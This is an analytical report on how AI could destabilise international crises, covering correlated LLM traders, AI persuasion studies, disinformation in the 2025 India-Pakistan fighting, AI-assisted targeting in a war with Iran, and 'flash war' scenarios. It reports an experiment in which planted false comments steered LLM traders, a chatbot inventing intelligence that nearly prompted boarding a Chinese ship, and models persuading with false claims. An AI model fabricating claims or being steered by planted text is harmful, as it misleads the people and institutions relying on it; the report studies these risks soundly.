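Traders who never copy each other will still move together if they make the same mistakes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) looked for this in three experiments in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They split each trade into two parts. The first responds to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and pushes the price towards that value. The second is the remainder.

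In a large crowd the leftovers should cancel out, provided they are independent. Let σ² be the variance of one trader's leftover part, N the number of traders and ρ the average correlation between any two of them. The variance of the crowd's average is then

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second stays the same, so the risk cannot fall below it. This is the same problem as with the two reviewers who overlook the same errors, but across a whole market.

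Ross and colleagues measured the correlation between models by giving seven LLMs 64 trading situations, with five attempts at each. The variance was 0.021 for a single model, and adding more models could reduce it only to 0.010, or by about half. A hundred independent models would have cut it to about 0.0002. The correlation was higher between models that did better on general tests unrelated to finance. Whether two models came from the same company had no clear effect, so a bank that buys from several suppliers may get less variety than it thinks.

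The link with capability is only suggestive, because it is based on 21 pairs drawn from just seven models, each of which appears in six pairs. Ross and colleagues also leave open why capable models converge. The cause could be overlapping training data, or training that rewards all models for the kind of answer people prefer.

The LLMs' similarity to one another was useful when their information was good. In the second experiment, LLMs traded a single asset over 100 rounds alongside "noise" traders, who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. The price followed the true value more closely when LLMs made up more of the market. When all the traders were LLMs, the average gap between price and value was 1.33 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and 2.10 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which traded more cautiously.

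The third experiment gave all the LLMs false information at once. In every round, each LLM read eight comments claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. If the display showed 120 and the price was 100, a trader who believed the comments would put the true value below 100 and sell, when the right move was to buy. The error grew with the share of LLMs, reaching five to seven times the baseline in a market made up only of LLMs. In that market, only 42% of Sonnet's orders pushed the price the right way, which is worse than chance. Under neutral comments, 100% of every model's orders had done so.

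This was close to a worst case. The comments were unanimous, included instructions to trade on the lower estimate and appeared in every round, and the market had no informed investor who might have profited by betting against them. The experiments also did not test the title's claim from start to finish. The first showed that capable models are more alike, and the third showed that shared falsehoods do damage, but the traders in the third moved together largely because they had read the same thing. Nobody has yet shown that making the models better makes a market do worse under the same falsehoods.

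The experiments conflict less than their headlines suggest. Hansen and Lee gave each trader a different hint, and the LLMs avoided herding because they relied on what they had been told. Ross and colleagues gave every trader the same false story, and a similar reliance misled them all. In the fund experiment, the instructions left unclear what the other investors would do, so the models' answers varied widely. The most likely lesson is that the stability of a market of LLMs depends heavily on where they get their information and whether they all get it from the same source.

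### How much AI already trades on its own

Markets made up only of LLMs are still hypothetical. Anand and colleagues report that large investors use AI to process market data and produce trading signals, that learning by trial and error is already common in algorithmic trading, and that systems able to act with little human oversight are only emerging. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, British financial firms classed 2% of their uses of AI as fully autonomous. That figure is probably out of date, because agents have improved a great deal since then, but it still gives reason to doubt that machines have already taken over finance.

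Whether an AI system places trades itself matters less than it seems. If a thousand fund managers ask the same model about the same news and place their own orders, their trades may be almost as alike as if the model had placed them. Supervisors would find this similarity hard to spot because firms guard their strategies closely. Anand and colleagues describe a 2024 lawsuit between two trading firms, Jane Street and Millennium, as a rare glimpse of such strategies.

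Anand and colleagues cite a model by Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann in which fast AI traders that share data sources make the change from calm to crisis more abrupt. Such a market could look healthier than today's on most days, with prices closer to true values, but give less warning before a crash.

### When a crash would matter to a rival

Most market accidents would remain a domestic problem. The Flash Crash was over in 36 minutes, the exchanges could cancel the worst trades, and no foreign government had reason for concern. A central bank can lend to firms that run short of cash. Even a serious crash caused by software should reverse once investors see that nothing has changed in the real economy, unless the crash has bankrupted an important firm.

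Automated selling would affect relations between states if it damaged a government's ability to borrow, pay for imports or keep its banks open during a confrontation. In November 1956, after Britain and France sent troops to seize the Suez Canal, investors sold the pound heavily. Britain called a ceasefire within days of landing, partly because it was running out of dollars. The United States, which opposed the invasion, blocked British access to emergency loans until Britain agreed to withdraw. Financial weakness limited how Britain could use its army, and an automated run on a currency might limit a government in the same way today.

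A rival might also be tempted to make a crash worse. Henry Paulson, the US Treasury Secretary during the 2008 financial crisis, later wrote that Russian officials had suggested to China that both countries sell their bonds in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two American mortgage companies, to force Washington to rescue them. According to Paulson, China refused. It had lent so much to the United States that the sale would have hurt China too. China probably has less reason to hold back now, since its holdings of US government debt fell from about $1.3 trillion in 2013 to less than $800 billion in 2025.

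AI companies' shares fell in the autumn of 2026 as investors worried about what those companies would earn and how they would pay for their data centres. Such a fall can happen in a market with no AI traders, so it is not evidence that automated trading is unstable. It is a different kind of risk, one that could affect the AI race by making money scarcer.

In a crisis, a government would worry most about not knowing who was responsible for a crash. After the Flash Crash, American investigators had the trading records and no enemy trying to mislead them. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page still dates the full findings to 30 September, almost five months after the crash, although preliminary findings came out on 18 May. More emerged in 2015, when American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with placing large fake sell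 orders that had contributed to the crash. He later pleaded guilty to manipulating the market, though economists disagree about how much his orders mattered that day.

If the same thing happened during a standoff over Taiwan, leaders would want an explanation within hours. They would know that hostile states run cyber operations and that false news reports have moved markets. Suspicious orders from an account in Shanghai might come from a saboteur, or from someone like Sarao who was only trying to make money. Leaders might have to decide how to respond before anyone could tell them which it was.

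## Can AI influence on public opinion narrow leaders' choices in a crisis?

A run on the currency can push a government to back down, but public anger can push it to keep fighting, because leaders may expect voters to punish a retreat. AI affects what people see and believe about other countries every day, so it could change how many options leaders will have before a crisis starts. Researchers have good evidence that AI can change opinions, but very little evidence that this has affected a decision about war.

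### Feeds, chatbots and fake accounts

AI influences public opinion in at least three ways. It ranks posts in feeds such as those of Facebook and X, it generates arguments for a position in chatbot conversations, and propagandists use it to fabricate images and run accounts that look like real people's.

Feeds probably reach the most people, but their effect on opinion is hard to measure. A team led by Andrew Guess of Princeton tried to measure it during the 2020 US election, with Meta's cooperation. For three months, some Facebook and Instagram users saw posts in chronological order instead of the usual ranking. They spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes barely changed. The experiment could not test everything that ranking does, because everyone else's feed stayed the same. If ranking rewards angry posts, politicians and journalists may write more of them, and users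 with chronological feeds will see those too.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, note that researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout from Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, in which 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. But people ran that campaign by hand, and Schroeder and colleagues worry about "swarms" of AI agents that keep their identities for months, coordinate with each other and adapt to whatever gets a response. People often judge an idea by how many others seem to hold it, so they may mistake one operator's thousand accounts for a thousand independent opinions.

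Schroeder and colleagues say this may happen, depending on how platforms rank posts and police fake accounts. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper about Africa, adds that a swarm must act with some autonomy, so a person who uses AI to manage several accounts is not running one. Many campaigns called AI campaigns may be run by people using AI in this more ordinary way.

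### How well AI persuades

The best evidence on AI persuasion comes from experiments with chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults each talk to one of 19 LLMs, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The most persuasive off-the-shelf model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from March 2025, moved their views toward its position by almost 12 points on average, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Talking to a model was 41–52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. A month later, 36–42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained.

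Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point to the persuasive effect. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Extra training raised the effect of one model, small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as an older version of GPT-4o. A government that wants a persuasive chatbot therefore doesn't need the cooperation of a leading AI company.

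*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with newer models, compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did.

AI seems to have been more persuasive than the debaters because it said more. It wrote almost 300 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, its advantage disappeared. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants were bad at noticing which claims were false.

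When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

### From the laboratory to a crisis

That decay is less reassuring about crises than about elections, because an opinion that lasts a month can outlast a four-day confrontation. But a propagandist would have to reach people within those four days. The typical conversation in the 2026 experiments took 14 minutes, and participants were paid to take part. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such conversations are hard to reproduce elsewhere, and that a message's reach usually matters more than its persuasiveness.

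The topics were also British policy questions, on which many people have no strong view. A person whose country is under missile attack is frightened and probably angry, and hears from the government, the television and the neighbours all day. We can't tell from these experiments whether AI would have less effect on such a person, or more if reliable news is scarce.

The evidence that AI persuasion can change what people do comes only from low-stakes choices. In one experiment, AI persuaded people to give Save the Children about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did. Joining a protest or changing one's vote is a much bigger step. Even if millions of people changed their minds about a war, a leader might ignore them.

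### Do leaders pay for backing down?

The best-known theory of why leaders might heed public opinion comes from Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). Fearon models a crisis as a contest in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. Leaders who back down suffer "audience costs", political damage at home that grows as the public confrontation goes on.

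Suppose a president rates giving up a disputed island at −10 and fighting for it at −30, and so would rather give it up. After weeks of public threats, backing down also carries an audience cost of 25, which brings its total to −35 and makes fighting the better choice. A rival who understands this may give way. But if the rival has been making threats too, both leaders may be committed before either learns that the other is, and they can end up in a war that neither would have chosen at the start.

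Fearon expected democracies to do well in such contests because their leaders have more to lose at home, which makes their threats easier to believe. This could also make democracies less suspicious of each other.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders usually keep their threats vague so they can back out. Voters care more about a policy's results than about whether the leader kept a promise, and they care about national honour whether or not anyone has made a threat. Authoritarian rulers don't seem to study a democracy's voters in the way the theory requires. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. They count Britain's retreat from Suez, which followed a clear ultimatum, as a case without punishment, although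 the prime minister, Anthony Eden, resigned two months later, citing his health.

Researchers still disagree about audience costs. The political scientist Michael Tomz found large costs in survey experiments in which people read about an imaginary president who does not carry out a threat. Snyder and Borghard reply that a survey draws attention to the abandoned threat in a way that the news may not. Gartzke and Lupu also doubt the theory but find Snyder and Borghard's historical evidence unconvincing. Audience costs could be large and still almost never appear in the historical record, because leaders who fear them will avoid making threats they might have to abandon.

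### How constant influence could change the price

Snyder and Borghard did find some audience costs where the public was hawkish before the leader made any threat, and this is where AI could matter most. In 1898 British and French forces met at Fashoda, on the upper Nile. The British public was furious, but the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, was inclined to be flexible. Under pressure from the public and the cabinet, Salisbury published the diplomatic letters, which showed France that he could not retreat. Months of hostile posts and chatbot conversations could put a modern leader in the same position. The public would punish such a leader for being soft rather than for breaking a threat, but the leader would have the same reason to avoid a compromise.

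AI could also make broken threats harder to forget. A feed might show users an old clip of the president's threat next to news of the withdrawal, roughly as Tomz's survey presented the two together.

A leader can also use the same tools to make a retreat more acceptable to the public. In another survey experiment, described by Snyder and Borghard, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that audience costs are much smaller when a president can shape how the public sees the crisis, especially by pointing to new information. A government with strong control over its country's feeds and chatbots should find this easy. It could back down more freely, but its rivals would know that and have less reason to believe its threats.

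Public opinion would also become harder for foreigners to read. Public anger makes a threat believable partly because it is hard to fake. If a few operators can produce what looks like national outrage, a rival's analysts must work out how much of it is real. They may dismiss a genuine warning, or prepare for a war that hardly anyone wants. The leader's own advisers read the same feeds and could misjudge the public mood too.

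### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India attacked what it called terrorist sites in Pakistan, and the two sides exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire until a ceasefire on 10 May. About 70 people died, according to Crisis Group's *India-Pakistan* (2025). It was the first time the two countries had fired missiles deep into each other's territory since acquiring nuclear weapons.

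False reports spread widely during the fighting. Khan, Raj and Khan (2025), in *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*, describe an AI-made image of the cricket stadium in Rawalpindi in ruins. One user's post of the image on X received 9.6 million views, though that figure does not show how many people saw the image or believed it. They examined 437 posts on X in detail and found that only 73 carried one of the platform's user-written corrections. Because the researchers started from stories that fact-checkers had already flagged, their sample cannot show how much of what people saw was false.

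Television spread the fakes further. An AI-made video showed a Pakistani army spokesman admitting the loss of two jets, and it reached prime-time debates before anyone exposed it, according to The News Minute's *Deepfakes, voice clones and AI images amplified disinformation on India-Pak conflict*. But some of the biggest false stories did not involve AI. Geo News' *Washington Post examines disinformation in Indian media amid war with Pakistan* reports that an Indian journalist received a message claiming that Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, had been arrested in a coup, and posted it at once. Major Indian networks then broadcast the story. There had been no coup, and Munir was soon promoted to field marshal.

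Officials on both sides repeated false material. Khan and colleagues show that the Indian minister Kiren Rijiju shared a report of a naval attack on Karachi illustrated with a photograph of a 2023 exercise. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Senate that Britain's *Daily Telegraph* had called his country's air force the "undisputed king of the skies". Geo News' *Fact-Check* found that the newspaper published no such article and that the front page Dar referred to was apparently made with AI. Alt News dates the speech to 15 May, five days after the ceasefire, so it can't have affected the fighting.

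Repeating a false story is also different from acting on it. The main decisions of the crisis have other explanations:

- **India's decision to strike.** India had attacked Pakistan after earlier massacres in 2016 and 2019. According to the Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), the question after Pahalgam was what form the attack would take, and hardly anyone doubted that it would come.
- **The American intervention.** On 9 May, after US intelligence suggested that India had launched a BrahMos cruise missile, Vice President JD Vance telephoned the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, and urged him to talk to Pakistan.
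- **The ceasefire.** India hit 11 Pakistani air bases early on 10 May, and Pakistan struck back at Indian bases. That afternoon, senior officers on the two sides agreed over a military hotline to stop.

The last two come from a chronology in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026). McClafferty also interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials, and concludes that the escalation was mainly deliberate. Each side thought it was showing restraint and the other was the aggressor, but this mistrust is decades older than generative AI.

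Other assessments disagree. Khan and colleagues write that online disinformation fed into the escalation, but their evidence is about posts, and they do not connect it to a particular military decision. RUSI's *Operation Sindoor and India-Pakistan's Escalated Rivalry in Cyberspace* judges that hostilities online "did not contribute to the military escalation". According to The Tribune (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute warned that a conflict so full of AI disinformation could have "easily spiralled". RUSI's view fits the public record best, but that record is incomplete because the leaders' discussions remain secret and McClafferty's interviewees were mostly outside observers.

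False stories may even have made the conflict easier to stop. Both governments declared victory, and McClafferty counts such face-saving accounts among the things that helped end the fighting. A government can accept a ceasefire more easily when its public already believes that its side has won.

The harm may come in the next crisis. On 12 May Modi promised that India would respond to any future terrorist attack and would not give in to "nuclear blackmail". Fearon had this kind of public commitment in mind, although he and his critics mostly study threats made during a crisis. If many Indians believe that the last conflict was a triumph, Modi may find it hard to do less next time. Many Pakistanis believe that they won too. One of McClafferty's interviewees called these conflicting beliefs one of the most alarming features of the crisis, because they encourage both sides to take more risks.

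### Are the fears overstated?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown. People who want false stories can already find plenty, so making more at lower cost should change little. Better fakes should not matter much either, since crude ones already satisfy people who want to believe them.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 supports this argument. Khan and colleagues found that old or unrelated footage was the most common kind of false material from both countries, and video game clips also drew millions of views. Indian viewers would have heard the false reports of a coup even without AI. AI Frontiers describes a growing problem in Ukraine, Gaza and the 2026 Iran war, and notes that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-made images, but reacting online is a much smaller step than ordering an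 attack.

The argument is much stronger for mass opinion than for the few people who make decisions in a crisis. In December 2016, a website published an invented story in which Israel threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, believed it and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry replied that the story was false, and the exchange went no further. But the two countries were not in a confrontation at the time, and neither had to act quickly. Asif was defence minister again in May 2025, when Indian missiles hit Pakistani air bases at night and he would have had less time to check a false story.

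## What happens to human judgement when AI helps choose targets every day?

Officers who approve air strikes can also run short of time to check their information. In the first 24 hours of the American and Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, AI software helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. One of the buildings they hit was a primary school. People ordered the strikes, but they relied on recommendations that software helped assemble in minutes, and experts disagree about how meaningful their approval was.

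### From detection to damage assessment

Armed forces describe targeting as a cycle. For targets that appear during a battle, the American version has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A drone's camera might pick up a truck that could be carrying a missile launcher (find). Analysts establish what and where it is (fix) and follow it as it moves (track). Staff choose a weapon, consider the law and the danger to civilians, and ask a commander for approval (target). A crew attacks (engage), and analysts study new images to see whether to attack again (assess). For fixed sites such as bases and factories, staff do most of this work in advance, sometimes by years, and keep the results on a list.

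The main American software for choosing targets is Palantir's Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains how people use it. In 2024 Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected it to 179 sources of data. Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target. An analyst confirms or corrects the label. The software then ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could attack the target, taking account of time, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same program. AI can therefore affect almost every step from finding a target to striking it.

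LLMs answer analysts' questions in plain language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and suggest what to do next. Anthropic's Claude model did this work during the Iran war. Anthropic had refused to drop its ban on using Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the model within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said he could not simply turn on a replacement because connecting a model to classified networks takes a lot of work. His problem shows how hard it is to withdraw a system that an army uses every day.

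The software saves a lot of labour. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps with a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000.

### Software that advises and weapons that choose

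Maven is a decision-support system, which recommends actions for a human to approve or reject. An autonomous weapon, as the Pentagon defines it, can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Such weapons are older than modern AI. For decades, some warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles by themselves.

Many Ukrainian drones are only partly autonomous. The pilot picks a target on a screen, and software steers the drone for the last part of the flight so that it can still hit the target if the Russians jam its radio link. A person has chosen the target but may be unable to reverse the choice. Letting the drone find its own target is harder. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, says in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets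 because the rest are camouflaged. The article also cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then.

In July 2026, American forces damaged Iran's naval base at Bandar Abbas with uncrewed explosive boats. The OECD's *US Military Deploys AI-Driven Unmanned Boats in Combat, Damaging Iranian Naval Base* (2026) describes the boats as guided by both AI and remote control, so it is unclear whether they made any choices on their own.

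An AI system that only recommends targets is little different from an autonomous one if the person reviewing them approves everything. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers in Gaza had often spent about 20 seconds on each person a system called Lavender marked as a militant, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military disputed this account and said that its analysts examined each target independently. If the report is right, Lavender operated almost autonomously, although it was formally a decision-support system.

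### How long is there to check a target?

American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the Iran war, or about 357 a day and 15 an hour, according to AI Frontiers. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a similar rate from the White House, with more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days. These included 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones.

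One reviewer working round the clock and dividing the time equally would have four minutes for each target. Ten teams working in parallel would have 40. But the pace varied a great deal. After the first day, it settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*.

| Pace | Targets in 24 hours | One reviewer | Ten teams | 100 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
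| First day | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 14 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| Four-week average | 357 | 4 minutes | 40 minutes | 6.7 hours |
| Later, busy day | 500 | 2.9 minutes | 29 minutes | 4.8 hours |
| Later, quiet day | 300 | 4.8 minutes | 48 minutes | 8 hours |

The table may make the first day look worse than it was. Central Command had a long-standing list of Iranian targets, so its staff could have checked many of them months before the war. But they may have had only minutes to check a mobile launcher that had come out of a tunnel and would soon drive off, whatever the average was.

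The number of targets is also a poor guide to the number of decisions. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, points out that several strikes may hit one target and that a single strike may involve several bombs. Reviewers also spend time on candidates they reject. If they reject half, the ten teams have 20 minutes for each candidate, not 40. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed targets in Iran, so outsiders can't work out the actual time per candidate.

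Reviewers can also spend more time on some targets than on others. Suppose that ten teams have an average of 40 minutes per target and spend only ten minutes on each of the easiest 90%. They then have more than five hours for each of the rest. This works well if they know which targets are doubtful. But a building listed as a naval base in an official database looks easy, so it would probably get only ten minutes even if the listing were wrong.

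### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school, which stood beside a Revolutionary Guard compound in the southern Iranian town of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the deaths at 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media counted 168. Trump first blamed Iran, and the US government has not accepted responsibility. But Just Security, a legal website, notes that the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks, and American officials have told several news organisations that US forces hit the school.

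*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the best account of the causes, which comes from officials who described an unreleased Pentagon inquiry to Bloomberg. The officials said American databases had listed the site as military for years. By 2017 the school had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Staff later entered the old record into Maven with other candidates, and Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day.

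According to the same officials, some users trusted Maven to point out stale or contradictory records, though it is unclear why they thought it would. The demand for an overwhelming opening attack also left less time for further checks. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. One person checking 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift would have had 43 seconds for each target, while ten people dividing the list would have had about seven minutes. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian harm teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

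Other sources put less blame on the software. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blame people. Semafor adds that people who saw only the old records, without comparing new satellite images with earlier ones, had no obvious reason to question the military label. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

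These accounts could all be partly true, especially if the warnings appeared in one program and the recommendations in another. They come mostly from anonymous people, some of whom may want to protect their own part of the targeting process from blame. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November. On the available evidence, people made the original mistake and AI helped them act on it faster. A recommendation from an expensive new system may also have made an old label look recently checked.

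United Nations investigators judged the failure more harshly, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. They concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

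After the strike, Palantir added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already found some. Central Command also tightened its procedures, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. An automatic check could well have caught the playground if it compared old satellite images with new ones. If it used only the same database, it would probably have repeated the mistake.

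### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when it is good. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants did an identification task in a national security setting, with help from a human or an AI system that the researchers described as either highly competent or less so.

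People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among people who knew the most. The difficulty of the task, the adviser's supposed competence and people's general trust in AI also affected the results.

This pattern is worrying because Maven is spreading fast. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir claims that the number has doubled every six months for over two years. If so, at least half of the users at any time have less than six months' experience with it. Many of them may know enough to rely on the software but not enough to suspect its mistakes. However, Horowitz and Kahn studied members of the public, and the experience they measured is not quite the same as experience with Maven.

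*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. But cadets in an experiment know that nobody will die if they make a mistake, so accidents remain an important source of evidence about how crews behave under pressure.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had misidentified both aircraft as missiles, and its crews had learned to trust it. Fifteen years earlier, the American warship *Vincennes* had shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Members of the crew had reported that the airliner was descending towards them, even though the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing.

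If CNN's sources are right about the ignored warnings, Minab involved both mistakes, because officials trusted the software's target recommendation but disregarded its warnings to check. People under pressure to attack may accept whatever advice lets them go ahead.

### Does faster targeting reduce mistakes?

The argument for AI in targeting is that commanders make better decisions when they have more information. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) accepts that AI could help soldiers understand a situation and share information as events unfold. A program can compare thousands of satellite images without getting tired, and an analyst who no longer spends 97% of the day collecting data has far more time to think. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without making them less rigorous.

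Commanders can also use the saved time to attack more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target, and that mistakes will follow. Noah Sylvia of the British research institute RUSI said in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that the faster tempo puts commanders under more pressure to produce targets. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* warns that such habits may become normal as the tools spread, and that speed may gradually displace human consideration.

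Both sides could be right, as some invented figures show. Suppose an army without AI attacks 100 targets a day and gets 2% wrong, or two mistakes a day. AI halves the error rate but raises the pace to 1,000 targets a day, so the army makes ten mistakes a day. If the war requires a fixed number of targets, the army still does less harm overall, because it finishes sooner and makes half as many mistakes in total, but it does more harm if commanders keep adding targets.

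The Iran war did not end sooner. According to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command had told the White House by July that the target list was mostly exhausted. Yet the fighting was still going on in late November. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the speed and scale of attacks with victory.

Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, says that in his experience civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI that copies existing procedures can spread such errors faster. He is more concerned with whether anyone checks the result afterwards than with whether a person or a machine makes the decision. He adds that armed forces rarely ask for software that helps them avoid civilians, so companies don't supply it.

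Nobody has published error rates for American strikes with and without Maven, so its average effect on errors is unknown. Minab still supports the critics on one important point, because commanders used the time they saved to mount a bigger opening attack, even though public evidence of a school and the technology to compare satellite images both existed. More checking would have required them to give up some of that speed.

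### Did AI widen either war?

There is little sign that AI has widened the war in Ukraine. The clearest escalations were leaders' decisions, such as Russia's use of North Korean troops in 2024 and President Biden's permission later that year for Ukraine to fire American long-range missiles into Russia. Ukrainian and Russian units use AI to make attacks more effective in a war that both governments are already fighting as hard as they can. AI has not set off a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict by reacting to one another faster than people can intervene.

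The war with Iran spread to American bases, neighbouring countries and shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. But Iran had obvious reasons to retaliate whether or not AI was used, since the opening strikes had killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. AI may have made strikes on that scale possible, and a president who expects to hit 1,000 targets in a day may find war more tempting. No public evidence shows that this affected Trump's decision to attack.

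The nearest thing to an escalation caused by AI came during the war, when American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. They did not go ahead. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays CNN's account, which rests on four anonymous sources. According to Torpey, a special operations analyst had used a chatbot that invented the claim about the cargo.

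Intelligence agencies have made this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea before inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found nothing. China was furious but could do little, since it had no naval forces in the region. It now has a base in Djibouti and regularly sends warships to protect its merchant ships in the Gulf of Aden.

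## How could interacting AI systems widen a crisis?

The false claim that nearly sent American forces aboard a Chinese ship came from a single chatbot. A mistake could do more damage if other automated systems acted on it before anyone checked it. Automated weapons might fire on each other too quickly for people to intervene. A false report might pass from the news to the markets and then to the armed forces. Someone might also deliberately provoke two powers into fighting.

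### Flash war

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, warned in Foreign Policy in 2018 of a "flash war", the military equivalent of a stock market flash crash.

Two fleets close together might each set their defences to fire without human approval, because a person would take too long to respond to a missile. If one system mistook a harmless drone for an attacker and shot at it, the other fleet's system would return fire. The first system would treat this as a new attack and fire again. After the initial mistake, the exchange could continue even if both systems worked as designed.

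Whether an exchange grows depends on how strongly each side responds. If every reply is 50% larger than the one before and takes two seconds, a single missile becomes a volley of about 58 within 20 seconds. If every reply is smaller than the last, the exchange dies out. Engineers can test their own side's rules for responding, but the result also depends on the enemy's rules, which are secret.

Physical limits would slow the spread of fighting. An American destroyer has about 90 missile tubes, and ships out of range need hours to arrive. The first exchange would probably stay local unless distant commanders, or the software that advises them, treated it as the start of a war.

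A stock exchange can halt every trader at once, but nobody has that authority over two navies, and the side that stops firing first may be hit. Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast that there is no good way to call a timeout in a war. Scharre fears a future, which some Chinese scholars call a "battlefield singularity", in which commanders could change the general plan but not control the fighting. Scharre thinks this might take several decades. So far, crews have seldom let even warships' missile defences fire automatically in combat.

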